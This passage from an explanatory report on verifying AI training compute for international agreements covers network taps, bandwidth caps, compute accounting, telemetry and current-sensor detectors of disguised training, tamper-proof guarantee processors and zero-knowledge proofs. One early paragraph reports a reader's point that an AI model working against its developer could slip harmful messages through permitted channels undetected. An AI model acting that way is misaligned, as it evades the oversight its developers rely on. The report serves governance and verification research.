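In inference, a pod of a few hundred chips can run a model on its own, so the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the pod and mainly text, files and commands cross the tap. In training, gradients pass between thousands of chips at every step. The verifier must therefore either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster and miss the traffic inside it, or randomly sample traffic from the cluster's fast internal links. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

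Verifying inference can restrict secret training. A pod of 256 Nvidia H100 chips running at peak speed could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the European threshold. A larger secret run would have to combine several pods and send gradients over tapped cables, and the prover would have to explain that traffic. Checks on inference could also cover much of reinforcement learning, where most of the chips may be generating attempts. If those chips were in separate pods, the taps would also record new weights arriving far more often than a customer service needs. A pod with thousands of chips would weaken these protections because it could hold a whole training run.

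One reader of the online draft of Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that exact repetition requires every program and chip operation to behave predictably, and that any software update could break it. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, and also worried that false alarms would give cheaters an excuse.

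Another reader asked about training spread across several data centres, where the verifier would have to secure the cables between sites, and suggested checking that the hashes leaving one site match those arriving at the other. Cankaya proposed randomly sampling the traffic on these cables, and expects larger data centres to make such training unnecessary. If he is wrong, the heaviest training traffic will run through cables outside the guarded buildings.

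Another criticism was that the prover controls too much of the record-keeping, including the manifest. Cankaya's design partly addresses this, because the verifier chooses the challenges and the evaluation site checks the manifest's labels against the data. But a verifier that chose only hashes labelled as answers to customers would miss a forbidden transfer labelled as a routine download, so it should draw some of its samples without looking at the labels.

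The same reader pointed out that the design addresses only cheating by humans. An AI model working against its own developer might send harmful messages through permitted channels, and its traffic would match the hashes because the chips did produce it. The risk of getting caught might not deter such a model either.

Like Shavit's inspections, the system covers only chips the verifier knows about. One reader objected that it therefore needs reliable chip tracking. Cankaya agreed but left tracking out of his design because he considers it a more political than technical problem.

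## The case for coarse limits and measurements

A network tap collects enough evidence to check almost any rule, but checking a rule against large training runs may take far less. If a treaty reserves a data centre for serving customers, the verifier only has to know whether a large training run is under way there. Training moves far more data between machines than inference does, takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, and draws electricity in a different pattern. A verifier may be able to detect or block training by measuring or limiting these physical quantities, without seeing any code, data or weights.

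### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Bandwidth limits work because only training requires copies of a model to combine their gradients. Each pod keeps its fast internal links, but only a very slow link connects it to everything else. That link can easily carry questions and answers, but gradients take far too long to send.

Scher and Thiergart worked out an example bandwidth limit for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, running in pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips. During training, each pod sends and receives about 812 GB of gradients per 6.2-second step, so its link has to carry 131 GB a second in each direction. When serving customers, the same pod reads at most about 40,000 tokens a second. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary, so the text needs only 85 KB a second. Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as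 text.

But a cheat would use methods that exchange gradients less often or in compressed form, which researchers have developed so that distant data centres can train together. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a cheat could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which lowers the bandwidth needed to 13.1 MB a second. They suggested a cap of 125 KB a second, which is about 1.5 times what the text needs and about a hundredth of what this kind of training needs. Slowing training a hundredfold would stretch Beam's 21.9 days of pre-training to six years.

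A cheater could also split the model between pods, with each holding a few layers. The pods would then exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply that these results take about 31,000 times as much space per token as text, so the cap would slow their transfer too.

At the cap of 125 KB a second, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. They also suggest metal enclosures to block hidden radio links, since a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for training.

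A pod of 128 H100 chips could still do up to about 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days. Larger pods serve customers more efficiently but allow more training, so the two sides would have to negotiate pod size as well as link speed.

### MIRI's test on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported that server's traffic every 15 seconds. They trained two language models across the servers, one dense and one a mixture of experts. Both runs averaged 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers. A text service running a model with 70 billion parameters averaged about 10 KB a second.

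Images and video take up more space than text, but they fit the same pattern. A service that generated 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images sent up to 700 KB a second at one request every two seconds. Five-second video clips caused less traffic because each clip took so long to compute. For this cluster, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard cap of 1 MB a second, or alarms that go off when traffic stays above that rate or exceeds 2 GB in an hour.

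They also tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a training method that needs little communication. Each server trained on its own for 500 steps before the two combined their results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB a second, which was easy to tell apart from inference.

The alarm worked better in this test than the cap would have. At 2 GB a second, the ordinary run needed about 1.4 hours to send 10 TB. Under a cap of 1 MB a second, the low-communication run would need about 28 hours to send its 100 GB, so training would be slowed roughly twentyfold. By Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama, the same cap would slow low-communication training only about thirteenfold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also say reasonable limits would slow training a hundredfold, but that would take a cap closer to 125 KB a second.

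Such a tight cap would block the image service. The problem grows with pod size. At the same rate per chip, 128 chips generating images would send about 45 MB a second, more than Scher and Thiergart's low-communication training run needs. Separate limits for each direction, which Scher and Thiergart recommend, could solve this because an image service sends large files but receives only short requests, whereas training needs heavy traffic both ways.

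Sarbakysh and Moskvin are fairly confident in their conclusions but list many ways their test was unrealistic. Production servers link their chips about 20 times faster than the servers they used. Their models fitted on one or two chips, while large services spread a model over dozens of chips in many servers, which have to exchange intermediate results even during inference. They did not test short research experiments or non-AI work such as weather simulation.

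The largest gap in the MIRI test is security. The monitoring program ran on the prover's own machines, so the prover could easily have falsified its reports, and the DiLoCo run was the only attempt at evasion. The test therefore supports the claim that training and inference differ enormously in traffic, but it provides little evidence of how a capable state would respond to a limit. A treaty would need a limiter that the prover cannot alter. Amodo, the engineering company studying network taps, has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors.

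### Accounting for chip time

A traffic cap is no use in a data centre that is allowed to train some models but not others, because permitted training needs the bandwidth too. Compute accounting can cover this case. The verifier estimates how much work the known chips did, subtracts the work the prover declared, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run.

Baker and colleagues describe three versions. The simplest counts the hours in which chips were active, for instance with an electricity meter on the power supply to each server. The verifier then converts the declared work into chip-hours:

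chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

If the result is close to the metered total, little time is left for anything else. The verifier still has to confirm the declared FLOP separately, for example by re-executing random segments.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips of the type that trained Beam, all active for 90 days. At peak speed they could do 1.75 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The verifier assumes that the declared work ran at 35 per cent utilisation, but the prover's engineers reached 40 per cent. The prover declares 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of permitted training, which would fill all the chip-hours at 35 per cent, so the verifier finds no discrepancy. At 40 per cent, this work takes only seven eighths of the time. The remaining eighth is equivalent to 12,500 chips for 90 days, enough for 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work at the same utilisation. That is nearly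 nine times the European threshold and 24 times Beam's pre-training.

The room for a hidden run is simply the error in utilisation multiplied by what the cluster could do at peak speed. It therefore grows with the cluster:

| Chips active for 90 days | Peak capacity (FLOP) | Hidden run that a 5-point error allows (FLOP) | Largest error that keeps a hidden run below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 points |
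| 100,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.57 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 8.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.057 points |

An error below 0.57 percentage points seems unachievable, because Beam's utilisation ranged from 21 per cent to 7.7 per cent in different stages of honest training. Baker and colleagues estimate that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, hardware and software. Developers' records of similar runs would narrow that range, but the method looks much better suited to clusters of 10,000 chips than to the largest ones.

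Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier assume a high utilisation, so that the prover gains nothing from unexpected efficiency. An honest prover with lower utilisation will then appear to be hiding work. If the verifier assumes 45 per cent and the prover reaches 40, 11 per cent of the chip-hours are unaccounted for, which in a cluster of 100,000 chips makes 11,000 appear to be doing secret work. The verifier could offer engineering help to reach the assumed utilisation, though a state may not want to help its rival in this way.

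The second version estimates compute from electricity use. The verifier records the power that the chips draw over time and multiplies the total energy by the number of operations a chip does per unit of energy. That ratio is hard to determine because it depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, apparently because of temperature. On the example cluster, a 2 per cent error in the total work done at 40 per cent utilisation comes to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a run above the European threshold.

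During training, chips also often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result and fetching it again. The repeats use electricity but don't count towards the model's necessary arithmetic, so a prover could describe hidden work as repeats. The verifier could limit how much repetition it accepts, but this would also restrict honest developers. Electricity use is a better guide for inference, which normally involves no repeats.

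Where to put the meters is also a trade-off. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the total includes fans, cables and ordinary processors, whose share the verifier has to estimate. Measuring each chip avoids the error in that estimate but may mean redesigning the server and fitting thousands of sensors. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, so that no monitoring device has to transmit anything.

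The third version counts chip-hours and checks whether the pattern of power use or traffic over time fits the declared work. This could make up for the first version's weakness, because a new technique that raises utilisation would probably change the pattern.

### Recognising training by its pattern

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably disguise training from sensors that measure only power and similar quantities. Experiments published in 2026 have been more encouraging, though almost all used only one chip or a few.

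In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic into and out of the chip. None of these reveals the model or the data. They collected about 117 chip-hours of data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop's to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

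They used these recordings to fit a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, missing about 1 per cent of training and wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of other work. On a type of chip not included in the data used to fit it, it classified at least 99.8 per cent of undisguised work correctly. This matters for a treaty because the verifier may not own every type of chip it has to monitor.

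In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari deliberately disguised training as other work. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and refitted the detector with the new examples, ending with 20 families of disguise. To test the detector against a disguise it had not seen, they fitted it to all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. It caught 92.2 per cent of the disguised training on average. The weakest result was 43 per cent, against a disguise designed with full knowledge of an earlier detector. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise because the chips also have to exchange data, and the detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. But these runs used at most eight chips in one server.

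Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favours the verifier because the backward pass takes extra energy, which a cheat can spread out over time but cannot avoid using. This argument is persuasive if the cheat needs to train quickly. A cheat with many spare chips could accept slower training, so the verifier also needs to know how much work each chip does in total.

With a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, about 3,000 of every 100,000 chips serving customers would wrongly appear to be training at any moment. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so the verifier could ignore brief, scattered alarms. That works only if the errors are random, because repeated measurements won't correct a detector that always mistakes some other kind of work for training.

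The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two possible cheaters: a customer who rents chips, and a company or state that owns them. A customer cannot easily alter what the cloud company measures, so the method could soon be useful for rented chips. An owner controls the software that reports the readings and could invent them or replay old ones, so the method would need protected hardware to take the readings, sign them and run the detector. Where such hardware is missing, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving the chip timed puzzles and memory tests, since a chip busy with other work answers more slowly.

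### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier could also measure the chip with its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a magnetic coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

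The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the program updates the weights, because this step mostly moves data in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them without having seen examples of that disguise. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule for detecting the drop.

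Both detectors learned from examples of training, so a cheat may evade them with a method the verifier did not anticipate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that learned only what the permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200 that alternated inference with short bursts of training, the monitor detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would again have to look for alarms that persist or affect many chips together.

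This method depends on a reliable recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, which at least revealed the problem. If the operator managed to run training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The verifier therefore has to control the recording and independently confirm what the chip is doing, perhaps by re-execution. Kimpson's model also had only 168 million parameters, about 1/3,000 as many as Beam.

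With an external sensor, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's own readings, but someone has to install and guard the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require continuous on-site monitoring. Sensors on thousands of chips would also have to work together, which these experiments did not test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests other signs of frontier training that appear only at this scale, such as the number of chips involved, steady operation near peak speed, and regular patterns of communication between chips.

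### Whether a coarse answer is enough

Cankaya's objection that totals reveal too little applies to all these measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that a bandwidth limit cannot even show which of two models a cluster is serving. They defend such limits for a narrower purpose, arguing that a few engineers could install a basic version within weeks, that it costs little, and that politicians and the public can understand it.

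The disagreement is partly about which rules matter. Scher and Thiergart's example is a ban on training above a certain size, and a coarse measurement helps a lot in checking compliance with that. It can't check a rule about data or required tests, however accurate the sensor is. It could still show which clusters need closer inspection, so that more intrusive methods don't have to cover every chip at once.

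Coarse limits and measurements can also protect privacy, but how well depends on what is measured. A traffic limiter can handle encrypted data because it only needs to count bytes. Detailed power or magnetic measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's design and even its weights from chips' physical signals. Their own detector lost little accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so the two sides could agree on a slower sensor. It would probably reveal less, but someone would have to test how much still leaks.

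### Where reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these methods work best on pre-training, where every chip does recognisable training work. In reinforcement learning (RL), a detector could correctly label most of the chips as doing inference and still miss most of the training run.

At most 60,000 of the roughly 290,000 chip-days in Beam's main RL stage went into updating weights. A verifier who counted only the chips that appeared to be training would therefore estimate this stage at no more than half the size of a large run (120,000 chip-days), when it was more than twice the size of a large run.

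Compute accounting avoids this error because it counts every chip-hour, whatever the chip is doing. But the verifier then has to establish whether the text generated during inference went to customers or back into training. Physical measurements alone cannot show this, so the verifier depends on the prover's description of the inference.

Bandwidth limits might slow RL in another way, because the chips that generate attempts need regular copies of the updated weights. Beam's weights take up about 1 TB at two bytes per parameter. Sending one full copy would take nearly 12 days over a 1 MB-a-second link and about three months over a 125 KB-a-second link. If the agreement allowed a fast connection every 48 hours for loading models, a pod could receive about 14 copies in four weeks, unless the verifier checked what the pod was loading.

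The hundredfold estimates do not show how much RL would slow down, because Scher and Thiergart based theirs on pre-training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether RL, or methods that update only a small fraction of a model's weights, could still produce large improvements under a bandwidth limit.

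## The case for proof by chips or by cryptography

Meters, network taps and repeated training all need equipment at the data centre, and re-execution also needs a trusted cluster that can hold the prover's secrets. Some researchers instead want each claim about a training run to come with its own proof, so that an inspector only has to check a signature or a short mathematical certificate. The chip, or a small processor sealed in with it, could sign a record of what the chip did. Alternatively, the prover could compute a cryptographic proof that the declared training produces the declared model. Signed records take little computation to make, but the verifier has to trust the hardware that signs them. Cryptographic proofs require less trust, but producing them still takes far too much computation.

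### From secure boot to a signed record

The hardware approach builds on features that advanced AI chips already have. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes the simplest, secure boot. The manufacturer signs its firmware with a private key and stores the matching public key in permanent memory on the chip. Whenever the chip starts, it uses the public key to check the signature and does not run firmware that fails the check.

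Secure boot keeps altered firmware off the chip but gives outsiders no evidence of this, so chips also need attestation. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control. The chip then signs these hashes with its own private key, which the manufacturer installed. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions. Attestation depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign false statements in the chip's name.

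Confidential computing extends attestation to the programs that a customer runs. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner and its other software cannot read or change. The chip also signs a hash of the code inside, so an outsider can learn which program is running without seeing the data. Cloud companies sell this to customers who don't want to trust the provider with their data. Some services still lack it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google rents out confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer this protection to customers who use its Gemini models through Vertex AI.

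*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are applying these tools to training. When a job starts, the server's main processor and its AI chip use their permanent keys to sign a record of the software they have loaded. They also sign a temporary key, which signs all data and code loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures and work out the FLOP from the code and the amount of data. If the developer wants to keep the logs secret, an agreed checking program could read them inside a protected area and sign only its conclusion, for instance that the run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP.

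Scale is the main technical limit. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked only within a single server, while frontier training uses thousands. In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the report, calls the existing technologies a patchwork. He wants to extend them to whole data centres and combine them with tamper-evident cameras. He also stresses the lack of standards, because governments cannot require or negotiate over a feature that nobody has precisely defined.

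A signed record also covers only work that someone chose to run under attestation. The owner can run other software on the same chips without producing a record, so the verifier still needs compute accounting to check that the signed work fills the time the chips were active.

### A small processor in a sealed box

Rival states cannot fully vet an AI chip, so Petrie and Aarne propose leaving it untrusted and adding two parts that others can examine. A small "guarantee processor" checks the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. They call the system flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, because the parties can update the rules if enough of them approve.

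If the aim is only to verify past work, the enclosure has to show whether anyone has opened it. One design embeds a mesh of fine conductors in the wall and derives the secret signing key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes those properties and destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign anything. Preventing future violations is harder, because the enclosure must disable the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits, before an attacker can disable the enclosure. Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors, but one for AI chips would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

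The guarantee processor works best if it handles all data entering or leaving the chip. The developer declares each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor recalculates random parts of the result. It can be much weaker than the AI chip. Checking the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The processors also encrypt the data they exchange, so each can identify which chips the data came from. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic would take the equivalent of 3 per cent of its computing power for its fastest links and 0.5 per cent for its slower links to the wider network.

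A full list of operations would grow by about 1 GB a second in a cluster of 100,000 chips, too fast for every processor to keep a copy. Enforcing a FLOP limit takes much less information. Each processor keeps a list with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Whenever a chip sends data, it sends its list too. The receiver adds any new entries to its own list, and where both lists have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the larger number.

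Suppose chip A has done 5 units of work and sends its results to chip B, which has done 3. B's list of the work done by each chip now reads A 5, B 3. B does 2 more units and sends results back to A, which has now done 9. A's list becomes A 9, B 5, which gives the correct total of 14. If the chips had exchanged only running totals, B would have sent 10 and A would have added it to 9 to get 19, counting A's first 5 units twice. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a list for a million chips takes about 30 MB, which is small compared with the data that chips normally exchange.

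A developer could still try to get around the limit by stopping a run just below it, exporting the weights and bringing them back as ordinary data. To counter this, incoming data would need an auditor's statement of where it came from, or proof that it had existed for some minimum time. If that minimum were three months and the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

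This method adds up counts reliably across chips, but it assumes that each processor can count its own chip's FLOP. The processor might use the chip's performance counters, the code it runs or its power consumption, and each of these can give a wrong count. The prototype mentioned in the 2025 report only takes detailed power measurements, so the counting scheme is still only a design.

### What exists and what needs new chips

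In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. The ratings come from published work, not new tests, and take the more cautious view where sources disagree. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because they have simpler and more demanding versions. These are the main examples:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
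|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls, reporting of runs above a threshold |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software checks of a chip's location, attestation with today's commercial chips |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters, attestation of whole training jobs, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches in chips |
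| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties sign, limits on networking built into chips |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as FLOP counting, are also the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using such counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and a separate enclosed processor for treaties.

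New hardware would take years to replace the chips used for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a change begun at the start of 2027 would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment.

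Retrofitting could shorten the wait. The network card is a promising place for a guarantee processor because it already handles traffic between servers, and data centre owners can replace it without changing the AI chip. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards in racks of Nvidia chips. But a network card, like a network tap, misses the traffic on the fast links inside a rack. Cankaya and colleagues mention other proposals, including tamper-proof enclosures for whole accelerators and small chips that monitor an AI chip's memory.

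### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For a training run, the developer publishes commitments to its data, starting weights and final weights, then proves that the declared procedure, applied to that data, turns the starting weights into the final ones. The verifier can check the proof with a small computer and learns nothing else about the data or weights. The developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement past this check, whatever hardware it uses.

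Like re-execution, however, the proof does not show what the developer's chips did. The verifier still needs a link to the physical machines, such as Shavit's snapshots or a network tap, and a way to find undeclared chips.

The difficulty with cryptographic proof is how much computation it takes. A proof system turns a computation into equations between whole numbers, called constraints, and the prover has to do cryptographic work for each one. An AI chip multiplies two decimal numbers and adds the result to a running total in a single operation. To prove that the chip did this correctly, including the rounding, the system splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checks how they relate. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that this takes about 90 constraints per multiplication and addition,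 and that one chip can prove about a million constraints a second.

One of the many matrix multiplications in Meta's Llama 3.1 multiplies a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, which takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ individual multiplications. An H100 could do them in roughly a millisecond, but proving each one would take 1,024 chips about 14 hours.

Freivalds' algorithm checks a matrix multiplication with much less computation than redoing it. To test whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether A × (B × r) = C × r. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If C is wrong, the test almost certainly fails. But the two sides of the equation add different numbers in a different order, so rounding makes them differ slightly even when C is right. Existing proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers first,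 so their proofs cover a slightly different computation from the one the chips normally do.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an estimate by Baker and colleagues that, even with such shortcuts, proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as a computationally efficient alternative to "prohibitive" zero-knowledge proofs.

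### Measured proving times

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes much longer, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves randomness. Garg and colleagues formulated zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023 and tried them on logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. *zkDL* (2023) presented a system that proved each update to a network with 10 million parameters in less than a second.

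Kaizen, published in 2024, handles long training runs by chaining proofs together. Each proof covers both the current update and the validity of the previous proof, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023). The last proof therefore verifies the whole chain, and the verifier does not have to keep a separate proof for every step. But each proof is slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, the 80,957 training steps of OPEN-1B, the exactly repeatable model, would take 2.3 years to prove one after another, and OPEN-1B is much larger than VGG-11.

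Later systems reached larger models by proving less. VeriLoRA, published in 2026, covers a type of fine-tuning that leaves the large model fixed and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the same type and reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the adapter's size. Its final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second. Checking proofs is therefore largely a solved problem, at least for adapters, and the prover does nearly all the computation.

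| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | A full training update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | A full training update | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | An adapter update | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

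The times are not directly comparable, since the models, hardware and proof systems differ. The October 2026 results for zkLLMPoT look best partly because it proves a model's score on a test rather than its training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves what the committed model scores on those texts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the computation needed for such a proof does not depend on the number of training steps.

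This proof would suit a rule about a finished model's test scores, but it does not show how much computation produced the model or what data went into it. Liang and colleagues also timed only the main operations, on sequences of 512 tokens, not a complete proof.

### An argument that the cost can fall

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of training are impractical only because of how researchers have built them. They propose proving randomly chosen parts of the real computation, using the chips' own number formats and rounding, whereas earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers and try to prove everything. Their paper appeared as a preprint on 3 June 2026.

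In one design, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and a private description of one training step before the run begins. During the run, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers for each layer of the model at every step. An auditor's tap hashes the traffic between servers, so the developer cannot invent consistent records of a computation that never happened.

The auditor can then challenge any step. The developer loads the weights for that step, repeats it on its own chips and feeds the intermediate numbers into a proof program. The program checks that these numbers match the earlier hashes and recalculates a random sample of the results. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a table have been changed, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss every change is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Each proof can also include a running count of FLOP and fail if the total exceeds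 the declared limit.

Checking a compute limit takes relatively few challenges. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use undeclared data, and seven random challenges have a 99 per cent chance of catching it. If it trains on 10 per cent more than it declared, the same chance takes 49 challenges. Extra training steps would also show up in the tap's count of exchanges between servers.

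Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's training costs for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 would rise by 2 to 10 per cent. A mixed programme of challenges would add about $326,000. They expect a usable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special chips.

Only part of this rests on measurements. When the authors trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips, making the results exactly repeatable slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, the largest item in their budget. But large runs usually split individual layers among chips, which this test did not do. In separate tests of the communication that such splitting requires, repeatable settings cut the bandwidth between chips by at least 64 per cent. The authors hope that a custom program can avoid this loss. The speed and size of the proofs are estimates, and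 the authors concede that the assumed speed may be optimistic. A proof of a "full step" takes an estimated seven hours on 1,024 chips and covers 2,048 tokens, whereas one training step of the Swiss model Apertus processed 16.8 million.

The paper lists thirteen open problems:

| Area | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | (1) Find a shortcut like Freivalds' that tolerates rounding. (2) Cut the 90 constraints per operation to between 30 and 50. (3) Prove a complete backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic for a model with at least a million parameters. |
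| Exact repeats | (4) Make the backward pass of attention repeatable with less than 5 per cent overhead. (5) Describe each chip type's arithmetic automatically. |
| Hardware | (6) Build an open tap that hashes 400 gigabits a second. (7) Match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model. (8) Observe traffic inside servers. (9) Tell hardware errors from cheating. |
| Wider use | (10) Cover mixtures of experts. (11) Cover reinforcement learning. (12) Cover training across several sites. (13) Convert ordinary training code into the required description. |

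The paper calls the third problem the riskiest, because failing to solve it would mean redesigning the whole protocol. The tenth and eleventh matter just as much in practice. The current design could not verify Beam's mixture-of-experts pre-training or its reinforcement learning.

Their main claim is partly persuasive. A verifier doesn't need a proof of every operation, and random sampling greatly reduces the computation required. But most of the saving comes from checking less, which weakens the guarantee. A change to 0.01 per cent of the numbers in a table would escape 4,605 samples about 63 per cent of the time, and steps that the auditor never challenges don't get even that check. The design is close to re-execution, which takes less computation because it needs no proof. The proof adds privacy, because the developer repeats the work on its own machines and nobody else has to handle its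 weights.

### Whether rival states could trust the hardware

A manufacturer that puts a secret key in a chip may be able to keep a copy, which its government could then use to sign false records. Ansari also warns that a hostile state could compromise a whole production run by adding a hidden flaw during design, production or packaging. This is worse than an attack on individual chips because every chip would look normal.

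Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of FlexHEG's guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could also run the same check, with the majority result accepted. These safeguards are plausible for a small, simple processor, but they do little for attestation by the AI chip itself, whose design is usually a trade secret. That kind of attestation therefore fits domestic regulation better than a treaty.

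The zero-knowledge approach largely avoids the need to trust AI chips, but the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues requires trust in the network tap instead. They would accept network cards with attested firmware at first, which again requires trusting a manufacturer. For an agreement between well-resourced rivals, they call for separate taps owned by the auditor, but nobody has yet built an open tap that is fast enough.

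### Physical attacks

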